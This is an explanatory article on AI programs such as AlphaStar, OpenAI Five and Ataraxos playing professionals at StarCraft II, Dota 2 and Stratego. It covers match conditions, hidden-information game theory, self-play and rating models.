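# Judging AI Victories over Top Players in Real-Time Strategy Games with Hidden Information

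## The games, the programs and the matches played

Real-time strategy games are video games in which players act continuously, without turns, and build an economy and an army to defeat their opponent. The best known is StarCraft II, published by Blizzard Entertainment, which professionals play for prize money. Team arena games such as Dota 2 and League of Legends grew out of the same genre and set two teams, usually of five players, against each other. Unlike chess and Go, all of these games have imperfect information, meaning that a player does not know everything that has happened so far. Between 2017 and 2019, programs from the laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI played professionals at StarCraft II and Dota 2 and won many of the games. People still disagree about whether the programs beat the best humans, because the matches differed in who played, what the program could see, how fast it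 could act and how much of the game's content was in use.

### A game of StarCraft II

Two players start at separate points of a map, each with a main building and a handful of workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, soldiers and vehicles (all called units), on buildings that produce better units, and on research that improves existing units. Deposits run out, so a player who wants to keep growing has to build new bases and defend them. A player wins by destroying the opponent's buildings, though the loser usually concedes long before that. A game can last up to an hour, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), the post in which DeepMind presented its program.

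Each player picks one of three races, which makes six pairings possible. The Terrans are human, the Zerg are a swarm of alien creatures and the Protoss are aliens with advanced technology. Each race has its own units, buildings and style of play. Professionals tend to specialize in one race because their knowledge of it only partly carries over to the others.

The map lies under a fog of war, which hides enemy activity outside the sight of a player's own units and buildings. To find out what the opponent is doing, a player has to send a unit to scout, and often loses it. Suppose a Protoss player secretly builds Dark Templar, soldiers that stay invisible unless the defender has something that can detect them. An opponent who scouts the right building in time can prepare at little expense, but one who does not may lose the game within a minute. The Protoss player could instead have spent the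 money on a second base and been richer five minutes later. Most decisions in the game involve similar trade-offs. A quick attack beats a greedy economy, a solid defense beats the quick attack, and the greedy economy outgrows the solid defense. DeepMind compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best.

Fog of war, which hides whatever the player's army cannot see, is easy to confuse with the limits of the camera. A human player's screen shows only a small part of the map at a time, and the player has to move this view to read details and give precise orders. The camera hides everything outside the view, including the player's own troops.

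Players divide the skill of the game into micro and macro. Micro is the control of individual units in combat, such as pulling back a damaged unit, concentrating fire on one target, or keeping an army out of a bottleneck. Macro is the management of the economy and production that support the army. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, asked 20 people to rate the program's macro but discarded the answers after finding that people used the term in at least three senses. A player with the smaller army can often win a fight through better micro. However, Korzekwa notes that simple StarCraft II bots had for years controlled dozens of units individually, in ways no human can, and still could not win a match against a highly skilled player.

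### Dota 2 and League of Legends

In a team arena game, each of the five players on a team controls one character for the whole game instead of building a base and commanding an army. The character is called a hero in Dota 2 and a champion in League of Legends. Computer-controlled soldiers march from both ends of the map along three lanes guarded by towers, and the players fight beside them, earning gold and experience that make their characters stronger. The team that destroys the main building in the enemy base wins. Fog of war applies here too, so when a lane looks empty, three opponents may be waiting in the trees.

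The games are difficult in different ways. A StarCraft II player has to divide their attention among hundreds of units and buildings, while a Dota 2 player controls one character and coordinates with four teammates. Dota 2 and League of Legends begin with a draft, in which the teams choose from more than a hundred characters with different abilities. How a character performs depends on the other nine in the game, so shortening the list of available characters makes much of what professionals know irrelevant.

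### Speed, rank and rating

The usual measure of a player's speed is actions, or commands, per minute (APM). StarCraft II professionals make more than 300, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Bots that control each unit separately make thousands or tens of thousands, according to DeepMind. APM counts keystrokes but does not measure how useful or accurate they are, which is one reason people argued over AlphaStar's speed.

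Outside tournaments, players meet on the ladder, a public online ranking system that matches people of similar strength. Blizzard runs a separate ladder for each region and divides it into leagues. According to Korzekwa, Master League holds the top 2 percent of players and Grandmaster only the top 200 in each region. Grandmasters are all very strong players, but the champion, who is also a Grandmaster, would beat some of the others nearly every time.

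Behind the ranks stands a rating, a number estimated from results that predicts the chance of one player beating another. The model for most such systems is Elo, which comes from chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of points that A should expect is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the Elo system, two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of one half, and a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 76 percent. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more when the result was unexpected. StarCraft II uses Blizzard's own version, called Match Making Rating (MMR), and strong professionals have ratings of around 6,000 to 7,000.

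A rating measures a player's strength against the opponents it has faced. This matters for programs because they play mostly in self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. On its internal leaderboard, DeepMind estimated one version of AlphaStar at more than 7,000 MMR, higher than the professional it was about to play, but the professional won. One game cannot refute a rating, but the estimate was based largely on games among programs, and a human may try things that none of those programs tried.

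### The programs and their contests

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II and presented it publicly on January 24, 2019. AlphaStar is a neural network that first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing in a league of several hundred versions of itself.

OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. The program ran five copies of a neural network, one for each hero on its team, and learned by self-play without using data from human games.

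The table lists the main public contests in StarCraft and Dota 2 from 2017 to 2019. Scores give the program's wins first.

| Date | Game and program | Human side | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2017 | Dota 2, an OpenAI bot that preceded OpenAI Five | Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion | 2–0 | One against one, both sides with the same hero |
| October 31, 2017 | Original StarCraft, four bots from different makers | Song Byung-gu, a Korean professional, at Sejong University in Seoul | 0–4 | One game against each bot |
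| August 5, 2018 | Dota 2, OpenAI Five | Five commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 18 heroes available; the audience picked the program's heroes in the game it lost |
| August 22–23, 2018 | Dota 2, OpenAI Five | paiN Gaming of Brazil, then a team of Chinese veterans | 0–1 and 0–1 | 18 heroes available |
| December 12, 2018 | StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Dario "TLO" Wünsch | 5–0 | In private; Protoss against Protoss on one map; TLO normally plays Zerg; no camera restriction |
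| December 19, 2018 | StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist | 5–0 | As against TLO, after a further week of training |
| January 24, 2019 | StarCraft II, AlphaStar prototype | MaNa | 0–1 | Live; the program had to move a camera |
| April 13, 2019 | Dota 2, OpenAI Five | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 | 17 heroes available |
| Summer 2019 | StarCraft II, AlphaStar | High-ranking players on the European ladder | 61 wins in 90 games | Anonymous; all three races; limits on camera and speed |
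| Early November 2019 | StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Joona "Serral" Sotala, world champion of 2018 | 4–1, from a forum post | At BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention; reportedly without his own equipment |

DeepMind kept the ten December games secret for more than a month and showed them on a broadcast on January 24, together with the one live game. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, put the human record at one win in eleven, and PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss* reported a 10–1 victory for the program. These totals combine games played under different conditions. TLO and MaNa faced eleven different agents, as Korzekwa points out, each trained to favor its own mix of units, so neither man played the same opponent twice or could use what he had learned in one game in the next. Ten of the agents could read every visible part of the map at once.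 The only agent that lost had a camera restriction, which gave it detailed information only about the part of the map it was currently viewing.

The camera may not have been the only cause of the loss. The eleventh agent had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. During the game, MaNa found a fault in how the agent handled its units and kept exploiting it. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training explain most of the result, but he could not rule out that the earlier agents had the same weakness and that MaNa needed six games to find it.

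DeepMind described the December matches as played under professional conditions and "without any game restrictions". This is partly fair, because AlphaStar played the ordinary commercial game. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* contrasted this with OpenAI's bots, which had failed to beat professionals the year before at a reduced version of Dota 2. But the agents had been trained for only one of the six pairings, on one map, in one version of the game (4.6.2), and a professional with only that preparation would do badly at a tournament.

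The ladder trial addressed several of these complaints. DeepMind and Blizzard announced it on July 10, 2019. European players could opt in to possible matches against AlphaStar, which DeepMind ran on ordinary accounts so that opponents wouldn't play differently against a machine. After 27 days of training, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5 percent of players on the European server. People spotted the program after 50 games, because three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period and their replays showed commands that a human could hardly have given. DeepMind then began switching accounts and continued the trial. The final version, with 44 days of training, reached the top 0.15 percent of the region's 90,000 players, or roughly the best 135.

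AlphaStar won 61 of its 90 games, 25 of 30 as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other two races. A player whose ladder rating is accurate should win about half the time, so the Protoss version was probably stronger than its rating at the time. The evidence that the Terran and Zerg versions were underrated is weaker. Korzekwa, who worked from replays and players' reports before DeepMind published its results, judged that AlphaStar was winning most of its games against Grandmasters but had not reached a rating that would make it the favorite in a rematch with TLO. He was guessing which accounts belonged to the program, and he may have been looking at an earlier version than the final one. Ladder opponents also met AlphaStar by chance, one game at a time, rather than in an arranged match. Scientific American reported that AlphaStar was not able to beat the best player in the world.

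The games against Serral would matter most for StarCraft if they were better documented. The score comes from franzji (2019), a discussion thread on the StarCraft site TL.net. On November 4, a user called sneakyfox wrote there that AlphaStar had won 4–1 with Zerg on both sides, and linked to two Twitter posts by TLO. TLO was in a position to know but was hardly neutral, since another user in the thread mentions his work for DeepMind. A third user objected that Serral could not use his own gear or set up his hotkeys (keyboard shortcuts), which professionals rely on for speed. A fourth thought the same two posts showed Serral playing as or against Protoss. Mamiit's *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* describes public computers at the convention on which any visitor could challenge the program, but does not mention Serral. If he played on one of those,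 that would explain the missing equipment, and the five games look more like a convention attraction than a match. The 4–1 score is probably right, but it is second-hand, and the conditions are in doubt.

The date, opponent and score of OpenAI's April 2019 match against OG are beyond dispute, and OG had won Dota 2's world championship the previous August. The doubt is about the game they played, because the two teams drafted from 17 of its more than one hundred heroes.

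No League of Legends match belongs in the table yet. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the champion team T1. The match had no date in April 2026, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, and by that autumn there were no reports that it had been played.

Observers drew opposite conclusions from the same results. In Scientific American's article on the ladder trial, Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, called AlphaStar essentially superhuman, while Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, said it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, closed its question *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* with the finding that no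 such defeat had happened by November 30, 2023, four years after the reported games with Serral. DeepMind placed MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* found that he had apparently finished 13th in the 2018 World Championship Series Circuit, which did not include the separate Korean league.

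## Why these games pose different problems from Go

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and know every move that led to it, which game theorists call perfect information. StarCraft II and Dota 2 lack perfect information because of the fog of war, and poker lacks it because players hold private cards. Simultaneous play also prevents perfect information, because each player has to choose without knowing what the other is choosing. In rock-paper-scissors, that choice is the only thing hidden, and if the players took turns, the second player could always win.

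### What a position is worth when players cannot see everything

An information set is a group of situations that look the same to the player who has to act. A StarCraft II player who has not scouted may be facing an army or a second base, and has to give the same orders in either case. In Go, every information set contains exactly one position. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random among options with set probabilities, such as attacking early in one game out of six. Players need mixed strategies when an opponent could prepare for a predictable choice.

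In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can look for the mixed strategy that guarantees the highest average result against any opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this guaranteed result is also the lowest average to which the opponent can hold that player. It is called the equilibrium value of the game. A pair of strategies that secures it is an equilibrium, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

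Suppose an attacker in a much simplified version of StarCraft can either rush, which means attacking immediately with a small army, or build up an economy. The defender cannot see which the attacker has chosen and has to choose between building defenses and building up an economy too. The table shows the attacker's chance of winning in each case.

| | Defender builds defenses | Defender grows |
|---|---|---|
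| Attacker rushes | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Attacker builds an economy | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Let p be the probability that the attacker rushes. Against defenses, the attacker wins with probability

0.3p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.3p,

and against growth with probability

0.8p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.3p.

Rushing more often lowers the attacker's chance of winning against defenses and raises it against growth. The attacker can only count on the lower of these two probabilities, which is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/6. Both are then 0.55. Let q be the probability that the defender builds defenses. A rush wins with probability 0.8 − 0.5q, and building an economy wins with probability 0.5 + 0.1q. These are equal at q = 1/2, where both are 0.55. So the attacker should rush one time in six and the defender should build defenses half the time, which gives the attacker a 0.55 chance of winning.

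If the defender can see the attacker's choice, the defender responds to a rush with defenses, which gives the attacker a 0.3 chance of winning, and to an economy with growth, which gives the attacker a 0.5 chance. The attacker therefore always builds an economy and wins half the games. Hiding the choice raises the attacker's chance of winning by five percentage points, so perfect scouting is worthwhile for the defender if the resources it takes lower the defender's chance of winning by less than that.

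Programs play Go by tree search. The program searches through sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies, and estimates the value of the position at the end of each sequence. It then works backward, assuming that each side chooses the moves that are best for it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, in which a neural network learns these estimates from self-play and the estimates guide the search. The method relies on each position having a value that does not depend on what else the players could have done before reaching it.

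In the example, the position after the attacker builds an economy has no such value, because it is worth 0.6 to the attacker if the defender builds defenses and 0.5 if the defender grows. The defender should build defenses if they think the chance of a rush is above one in six, and grow if they think it is lower. The position's value therefore depends on how likely the defender thinks a rush is, even though the attacker did not rush.

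Suppose Blizzard weakens the rush so that it beats a growing opponent with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. An attacker who builds an economy still wins with probability 0.6 against defenses and 0.5 against growth. But the defender now has less to fear from a rush and builds defenses in only a quarter of games, which lowers that attacker's overall chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.525. In the version where the defender can see what the attacker is doing, weakening the rush changes nothing, because the attacker never rushes.

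Search can go wrong even when it starts from the right beliefs. If the defender assumes that the attacker rushes one time in six, building defenses and growing are equally good. A search for the best move could then settle on growing every time. An attacker who noticed would rush in every game and win 80 percent of them. The defender needs to mix the two choices at the right frequencies, which a search for a single best move does not supply.

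According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), the value of a decision in these games depends on how the players will act later. It also depends on how they acted before and how they would have acted in situations that did not arise, because both affect what a player should believe about the hidden part of the game. Dave Churchill, the researcher who doubted that AlphaStar was near world-champion level, told Smithsonian Magazine that much of StarCraft strategy is working out "what your opponent could have, what they couldn't have" and what to do about it.

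### Search in poker and Stratego

Search is still possible when information is hidden, but it takes more computation. In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, which can be any of 1,326 combinations. A program can keep a probability for every hand that each player might hold and search over these probabilities along with the cards on the table. Libratus, a program for two-player poker, outplayed champions in 2017, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). It made unusually large bets that top players did not use at the time.

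This approach needs more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, and in Stratego it needs too much to be practical. Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and the pieces reveal their rank only when they fight. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that gave up search for this reason and used self-play to learn a strategy close to equilibrium. DeepNash reached the level of human experts, but some humans still ranked above it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as third on Gravon, an online platform for the game.

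Ataraxos, the program that Sokota and colleagues built, returned to using search and beat the strongest human player, Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15 of their 20 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The conditions favored Niemeijer in one respect, because the games took place over three weeks, which gave him time to look for weaknesses in a program he knew would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, attendees played it 40 more times and won twice.

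Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the enemy pieces from a neural network trained to guess them. It plays out each candidate move from these arrangements, up to 40 moves deep, with its own network playing both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then shifts its probabilities toward the better moves by a limited amount and draws a move at random from these adjusted probabilities. In the rush example, this would mean adjusting how often to rush instead of switching to rushing every time. The search took about 1.26 seconds per move. Training cost a few thousand dollars, which Sokota and colleagues estimate is about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost.

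### Early accounts of the challenge

Researchers proposed real-time strategy games as a problem for AI well before programs could play them. Buro and Furtak, in *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*, expanded on a poster from a 2003 conference. They observed that strong programs existed mostly for slow, turn-based games with perfect information, where a computer could beat human planning by "mere enumeration". Real-time strategy games, they argued, also demanded the following:

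- planning against an opponent in real time
- decisions under uncertainty
- learning an opponent's habits
- reasoning about space and time
- managing resources
- cooperating with allies
- finding paths for hundreds of moving units

Some of these problems had less to do with hidden information than with how much was happening in the game. One example is a Warcraft II map on which every player starts behind a strip of trees. People soon realize they have to cut through the trees to reach the gold mine in the center. The computer player started cutting only when it had run out of gold, and it lost.

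Ten years later, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, still found humans far ahead. On a ladder that ranked players from E up to A+ and Olympic, the best bots stood between D and D+, while average amateurs stood between C+ and B. Most bots split the game into tasks such as strategy, tactics and scouting, and getting these parts to work together was an unsolved problem.

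Buro and Churchill (2012), in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, warned that complexity alone was not a convincing reason to study these games. The games interested them because people coped with the complexity and machines did not. The warning also applies to judging milestones, since it is easy to invent an enormous game that nobody plays well.

In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard released software for training programs to play StarCraft II. The paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) tested standard learning methods with this software. On small exercises, such as moving a soldier to a marked spot, the programs did about as well as a novice. On the full game, they made no significant progress.

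### Time, choices and length

A chess player may spend several minutes on a move. In the original StarCraft, which runs at 24 frames per second, the situation can change every 42 milliseconds, and StarCraft II updates 22.4 times per second at its faster setting. Orders also take time to carry out, so a player has to act on where things will be. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames per second, or 7.5 times per second. This pace leaves little time for the kind of search that Go programs use. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five relied mainly on what their networks had learned in training, and the networks chose actions directly during a game.

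A Go player has about 250 legal moves on average and a chess player about 35, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions for each hero. AlphaStar chose among about 10^26, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues). It had to pick a type of action, any subset of its units to carry it out, a target, and when to act next.

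The figure of 10^26 depends on AlphaStar's interface as well as on StarCraft II itself. The 2017 paper estimated about 10^8 choices for an interface built around pointing and clicking. For the original StarCraft, Ontañón and colleagues estimated between 10^50 and 10^200, assuming that a program can give each of 50 to 200 units one of about ten orders at the same moment. Many of these choices barely differ, since sending a soldier to one spot or the spot beside it usually has the same result, whereas placing a Go stone one point over can lose the game. A large action space is a problem for a program that learns by trying actions at random, but StarCraft II is not harder than Go in proportion to its number of choices.

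These games also involve many more decisions than Go. Berner and colleagues report that a chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150, while OpenAI Five takes roughly 20,000 steps in a 45-minute game of Dota 2. An AlphaStar game lasted about ten minutes and contained thousands of actions.

Long games make it hard to learn which decisions mattered. A StarCraft II player may choose in the second minute which units to build and find out in the eighth, when the armies meet, whether the choice was right. If the program loses, any of thousands of other actions could be the cause. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so it learns to avoid them. To discover that aircraft could be better, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of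 thousands of steps by chance. AlphaStar avoided this problem by learning from human games first. OpenAI Five received extra rewards during training for intermediate results such as collecting resources, so it did not have to learn from wins and losses alone.

### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

The quick attack, the solid defense and the greedy economy beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which causes trouble for self-play. A program training against itself may learn the quick attack, then the defense that beats it, then the greedy economy that beats the defense, and end up with a strategy that loses to the quick attack.

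Vinyals and colleagues measured this problem in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. Programs trained by self-play alone reached nearly the same rating as programs that also practiced against their predecessors (1,519 against 1,540), so the ratings barely showed that the self-play programs had forgotten more. Their win rate against the past version that beat them most often averaged 46 percent, compared with about 70 percent for methods that kept old opponents in training.

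Circles also make it unclear what "the best player" means. Suppose A beats B in 60 percent of games, B beats C in 60 percent and C beats A in 60 percent. If all three play each other equally often, they each win half their games and end up with the same Elo rating, which implies even games in all three pairings. If A mostly plays B, A will look like the best player but still lose most games against C. A player's rating therefore doesn't measure their exploitability, which is how much they can lose to the opponent best suited to beat them.

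In theory a mixed strategy solves the problem, since an equilibrium mixture leaves no opponent with an advantage. DeepMind applied this idea against TLO and MaNa by drawing its agents from the mixture of league members that was hardest for the rest of the league to exploit. Changing agents from game to game was therefore part of the program's strategy. But a mixture that was hard for other league members to exploit might still be exploitable by a human.

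*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go, too, contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. In the proof, two players use moves that do not yet decide the game to signal which strategy each is following, and the player whose strategy is meant to lose then loses on purpose. With enough room for signals, any pattern of wins and losses is possible, including one enormous circle. Games like StarCraft and Dota have room for at least 36,000 bits of signaling even when cut to ten minutes, compared with at least 1,000 for Go.

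Nobody who wants to win would play this way, so we can learn little about professionals from the proof. A hypothesis that Czarnecki and colleagues tested on nine games is more relevant to them. It holds that circles are common among middling strategies and become rare among the strongest, so the space of strategies is shaped like a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in real-world chess, based on a count of circles of three. If this also holds for StarCraft II, the top professionals can be placed in something close to a true ranking. A program could still not fit this ranking, because training can produce a player that is superb in most situations but helpless in one that any professional would handle.

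### What complexity results show

Computer scientists also compare games by their worst-case difficulty, measured by how fast the time needed to decide whether a player can force a win grows with the size of the board. J. M. Robson showed in 1983 that this time grows exponentially for Go under the Japanese rules for repeated captures. John Reif showed in 1984 that it can grow doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, in games where each player can hide part of the position. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that when players remember everything they have seen and done, a computer can solve a two-player game of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with the size of its full tree of possible plays, but for the games that people play, this tree is far too large to write down.

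These results support the intuition that hiding information makes games harder, but they do not measure how hard it is to beat a person at StarCraft II. They concern perfect play in the hardest positions on ever larger boards. Tournament Go uses one board size, and a program needs only to play better than its opponent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol in 2016 even though Go's worst-case difficulty is exponential.

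The number of possible positions is also a poor guide to how hard a game is for a program. Ontañón and colleagues cite estimates of 10^50 for chess, 10^80 for two-player no-limit hold'em and 10^170 for Go. For StarCraft, they calculate about 10^1685 just from the ways to place 400 units on a map of 128 by 128 squares. No-limit hold'em has far fewer positions than Go, but programs beat champions at Go first.

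### Which property makes the difference

A game that combines some of these properties without the others can help show what makes a game hard for programs. Generals.io is a small online strategy game with fog of war, in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Both players move at the same time, once every half second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on four graphics processors for seven days. They entered it on the public ladder for two months, and it came first in all ten weekly standings. By September 20, 2026, it had beaten the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

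The table compares this game with the others. For Stratego, the average number of steps per game comes from dividing the 208 billion steps of Ataraxos's training by its 163 million finished games.

| Game | What a player cannot see | Choices at a step | Steps in a game | Pace | Notable result against leading humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Nothing | About 35 | About 80 | Turns | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
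| Go | Nothing | About 250 | About 150 | Turns | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
| Two-player hold'em | Two cards, 1,326 combinations | Fold, call or one of many bets | A few per hand | Turns | Libratus outplayed champions in 2017 |
| Stratego | 40 pieces, over 10^33 arrangements | One move of one piece | About 1,300 in self-play | Turns | Ataraxos beat Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws |
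| Generals.io | Areas away from a player's own territory | A few thousand at most | About 730 in self-play | One move every half second | 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest players |
| Dota 2 | Areas out of the team's sight | 8,000 to 80,000 per hero | About 20,000 | Real time | OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 in 2019, with 17 heroes |
| StarCraft II | Areas out of the player's sight | About 10^26 | Thousands of actions | Real time | AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0 in 2018, without a camera restriction |

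Programs beat top poker players a year after they beat top Go players, so hidden information alone did not hold them back for long. The number of choices and the length of the game do not explain the order in which programs beat top players either. Dota 2 and StarCraft II have far more choices and far longer games than Stratego, but programs were beating professionals at them several years before one beat the best Stratego player. Stratego stands out because it hides so much for so long. A StarCraft II player can send a scout to look at the enemy base, while a Stratego player usually has to risk a piece to learn what another piece is.

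This comparison is at best weak evidence. The dates depend on how much work people put into each game and on how methods improved in the meantime. AlphaStar's and OpenAI Five's wins also came with restrictions that the Stratego match did not have. The comparison does show that a single number such as 10^26 is not enough to judge a game's difficulty.

Generals.io also weakens the case that fog, real time and circular strategies together require elaborate training. Straka and colleagues used neither human games nor a league of earlier versions, and they rewarded the program only for winning. They did start the two bases close together and move them apart as the program improved, because a program that still plays at random almost never finds a distant base. They also entered an average of the network's recent versions instead of the latest one, and suspect that this kept it from forgetting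 how to handle older opponents. But the game is much simpler than StarCraft II. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how large an army each player has, so a player always knows how large the threat is but may not know where it is.

### Real-time play is hard for people too

These figures describe the game a program faces, but its human opponent faces the same game. A professional who makes 300 actions per minute acts five times per second, while the game updates 22 times per second and may give them up to 200 units to command. Human players leave most of the available choices unused because they don't have time to make them. Ontañón and colleagues' figure of up to 10^200 choices is based on a player who can give every unit its own order at once. Only a machine can do that, so part of the game's complexity could give it an advantage.

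StarCraft II may be easier for a fast program to win than its complexity suggests. In Go, a human can think for minutes about a move, and a mistake in strategy gives the opponent a lasting advantage. In a real-time game, a program with a mediocre plan may still win because it always builds workers on time and never loses a soldier it could have saved. StarCraft's designers balanced the game for human dexterity and reaction times. DeepMind accepted that removing those limits changes the nature of the game, so it restricted AlphaStar's speed.

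Even amateurs could still beat the earlier bots in 2017, despite the bots' speed. A program apparently has to play reasonably well before its speed helps. After that, observers cannot tell from the score whether it won by making better decisions or simply by making more of them.

Generals.io allows a cleaner test because it limits both players to one move every half second. The program won 74 percent of its games against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, and it cannot have done so by making more moves. It may still have benefited from the time limit, since a human has only half a second to read the board and choose each move. A match at five seconds per move would show how much of the program's lead depends on this time pressure.

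## Who counts as a top player, and what counts as beating one

A "top player" can mean any professional, a highly ranked professional, one of the ten best in the world, or the reigning champion. These players differ greatly in strength. Strong StarCraft II professionals have ratings between about 6,000 and 7,000, and under Blizzard's rating model a player at 7,000 beats one at 6,000 in 96 percent of games. A claim of victory also depends on how many games the two sides played and whether the human had time to learn how the program plays.

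### The opponents

TLO was a professional Zerg player, but he played Protoss when he lost to AlphaStar in December 2018, because the program could only play Protoss against Protoss. He prepared by playing about a hundred games as Protoss. According to Synced (2019), he rated his own Protoss play as "not pro level", though probably still in the top percentile of all players. DeepMind called him a Grandmaster-level Protoss player. Both descriptions may be right, since a player can reach Grandmaster without being a professional.

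MaNa specialized in Protoss, so this objection does not apply to him. DeepMind claimed he was among the ten strongest Protoss players, but if the three races had equally many strong players, the tenth-best Protoss player would be about thirtieth overall. MaNa also appears to have placed 13th in a circuit that left out the Korean league, which suggests he was a ranked professional outside the world's top ten. AI Impacts concludes from the match that AlphaStar played at a broadly high professional level, but does not conclude that it was stronger than MaNa in general.

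Serral is the strongest StarCraft II player AlphaStar is reported to have beaten. He won the world championship in 2018, a year before the games at BlizzCon, so a rule that requires the "reigning champion" needs a date on which the player must hold the title. His games are also the worst documented, since the score comes only from a post in the forum thread where franzji and others discussed AlphaStar. Serral reportedly played without his own equipment.

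The Dota 2 team OG were reigning champions when they played an arranged public match. They are the only opponents who clearly meet the strictest definition of a top player, although the match used a reduced list of heroes. OG's five players also won their title as a team, so beating them together does not show that a program could beat each of them one-on-one.

| Opponent | Professional | Ranked professional | One of the ten best | Reigning champion |
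|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLO | Yes, as a Zerg player | Not as a Protoss player | No | No |
| MaNa | Yes | Yes | Only among Protoss players, according to DeepMind | No |
| Serral | Yes | Yes | Very probably | Champion of the previous year |
| OG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the arranged matches, the laboratory had a say in both the opponent and the date. A laboratory can wait until its own tests suggest it will win. If it plays in private, as DeepMind did in December 2018, it can also hide a defeat. There is no sign that DeepMind did so, and it broadcast the live game it lost. But a score is stronger evidence when the laboratory has announced the opponent and the number of games in advance.

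The champion may not be the hardest opponent for a program. If strategies beat one another in a circle, a lower-ranked professional whose style works well against the program could do better than the champion. A match against any single player cannot rule this out.

### A place on the ladder

A ladder trial avoids some of these problems because the program plays many opponents whom the laboratory does not choose. In AlphaStar's trial, Blizzard's matchmaking system picked opponents from the players who had opted in, as most players had. The researchers had no control over this system, according to *Reporting Summary*, a form that accompanied the AlphaStar paper (Vinyals, 2019).

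In the trial's best-known result, AlphaStar reached the top 0.15 percent of about 90,000 ranked European players. A percentile depends on who else is on the ladder. If 90,000 beginners had joined, a player in 135th place would have moved from the top 0.15 percent to the top 0.075 percent without getting any better. A rank on the European ladder is also little evidence of how the program would have done against professionals who play in Korea.

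Vinyals and colleagues report that the ratings behind the final AlphaStar's percentile were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. They checked their rating method on the 200 most recent matches of TLO, a professional player, and got 6,334, almost the same as his official rating. The final AlphaStar was therefore rated below TLO with all three races, although an earlier version had beaten him 5–0. But TLO lost those five games as Protoss and presumably earned his rating mostly as Zerg, and the earlier version played under looser limits.

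Blizzard's model turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. For a player with rating r and an opponent with rating s, both well established, the chance is approximately

P = Φ((r − s)/568),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below x. This has the same purpose as the Elo formula, but the points are worth less. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 percent in Elo and a 64 percent chance of winning in Blizzard's model.

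By this formula, AlphaStar would have won 46 percent of its games against TLO as Protoss, 31 percent as Terran and 19 percent as Zerg. Against a professional rated 7,000, the Protoss version would have won 10 percent. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's ladder results closely matched the formula's predictions, which is some reason to trust these estimates, but they had few games against players that strong.

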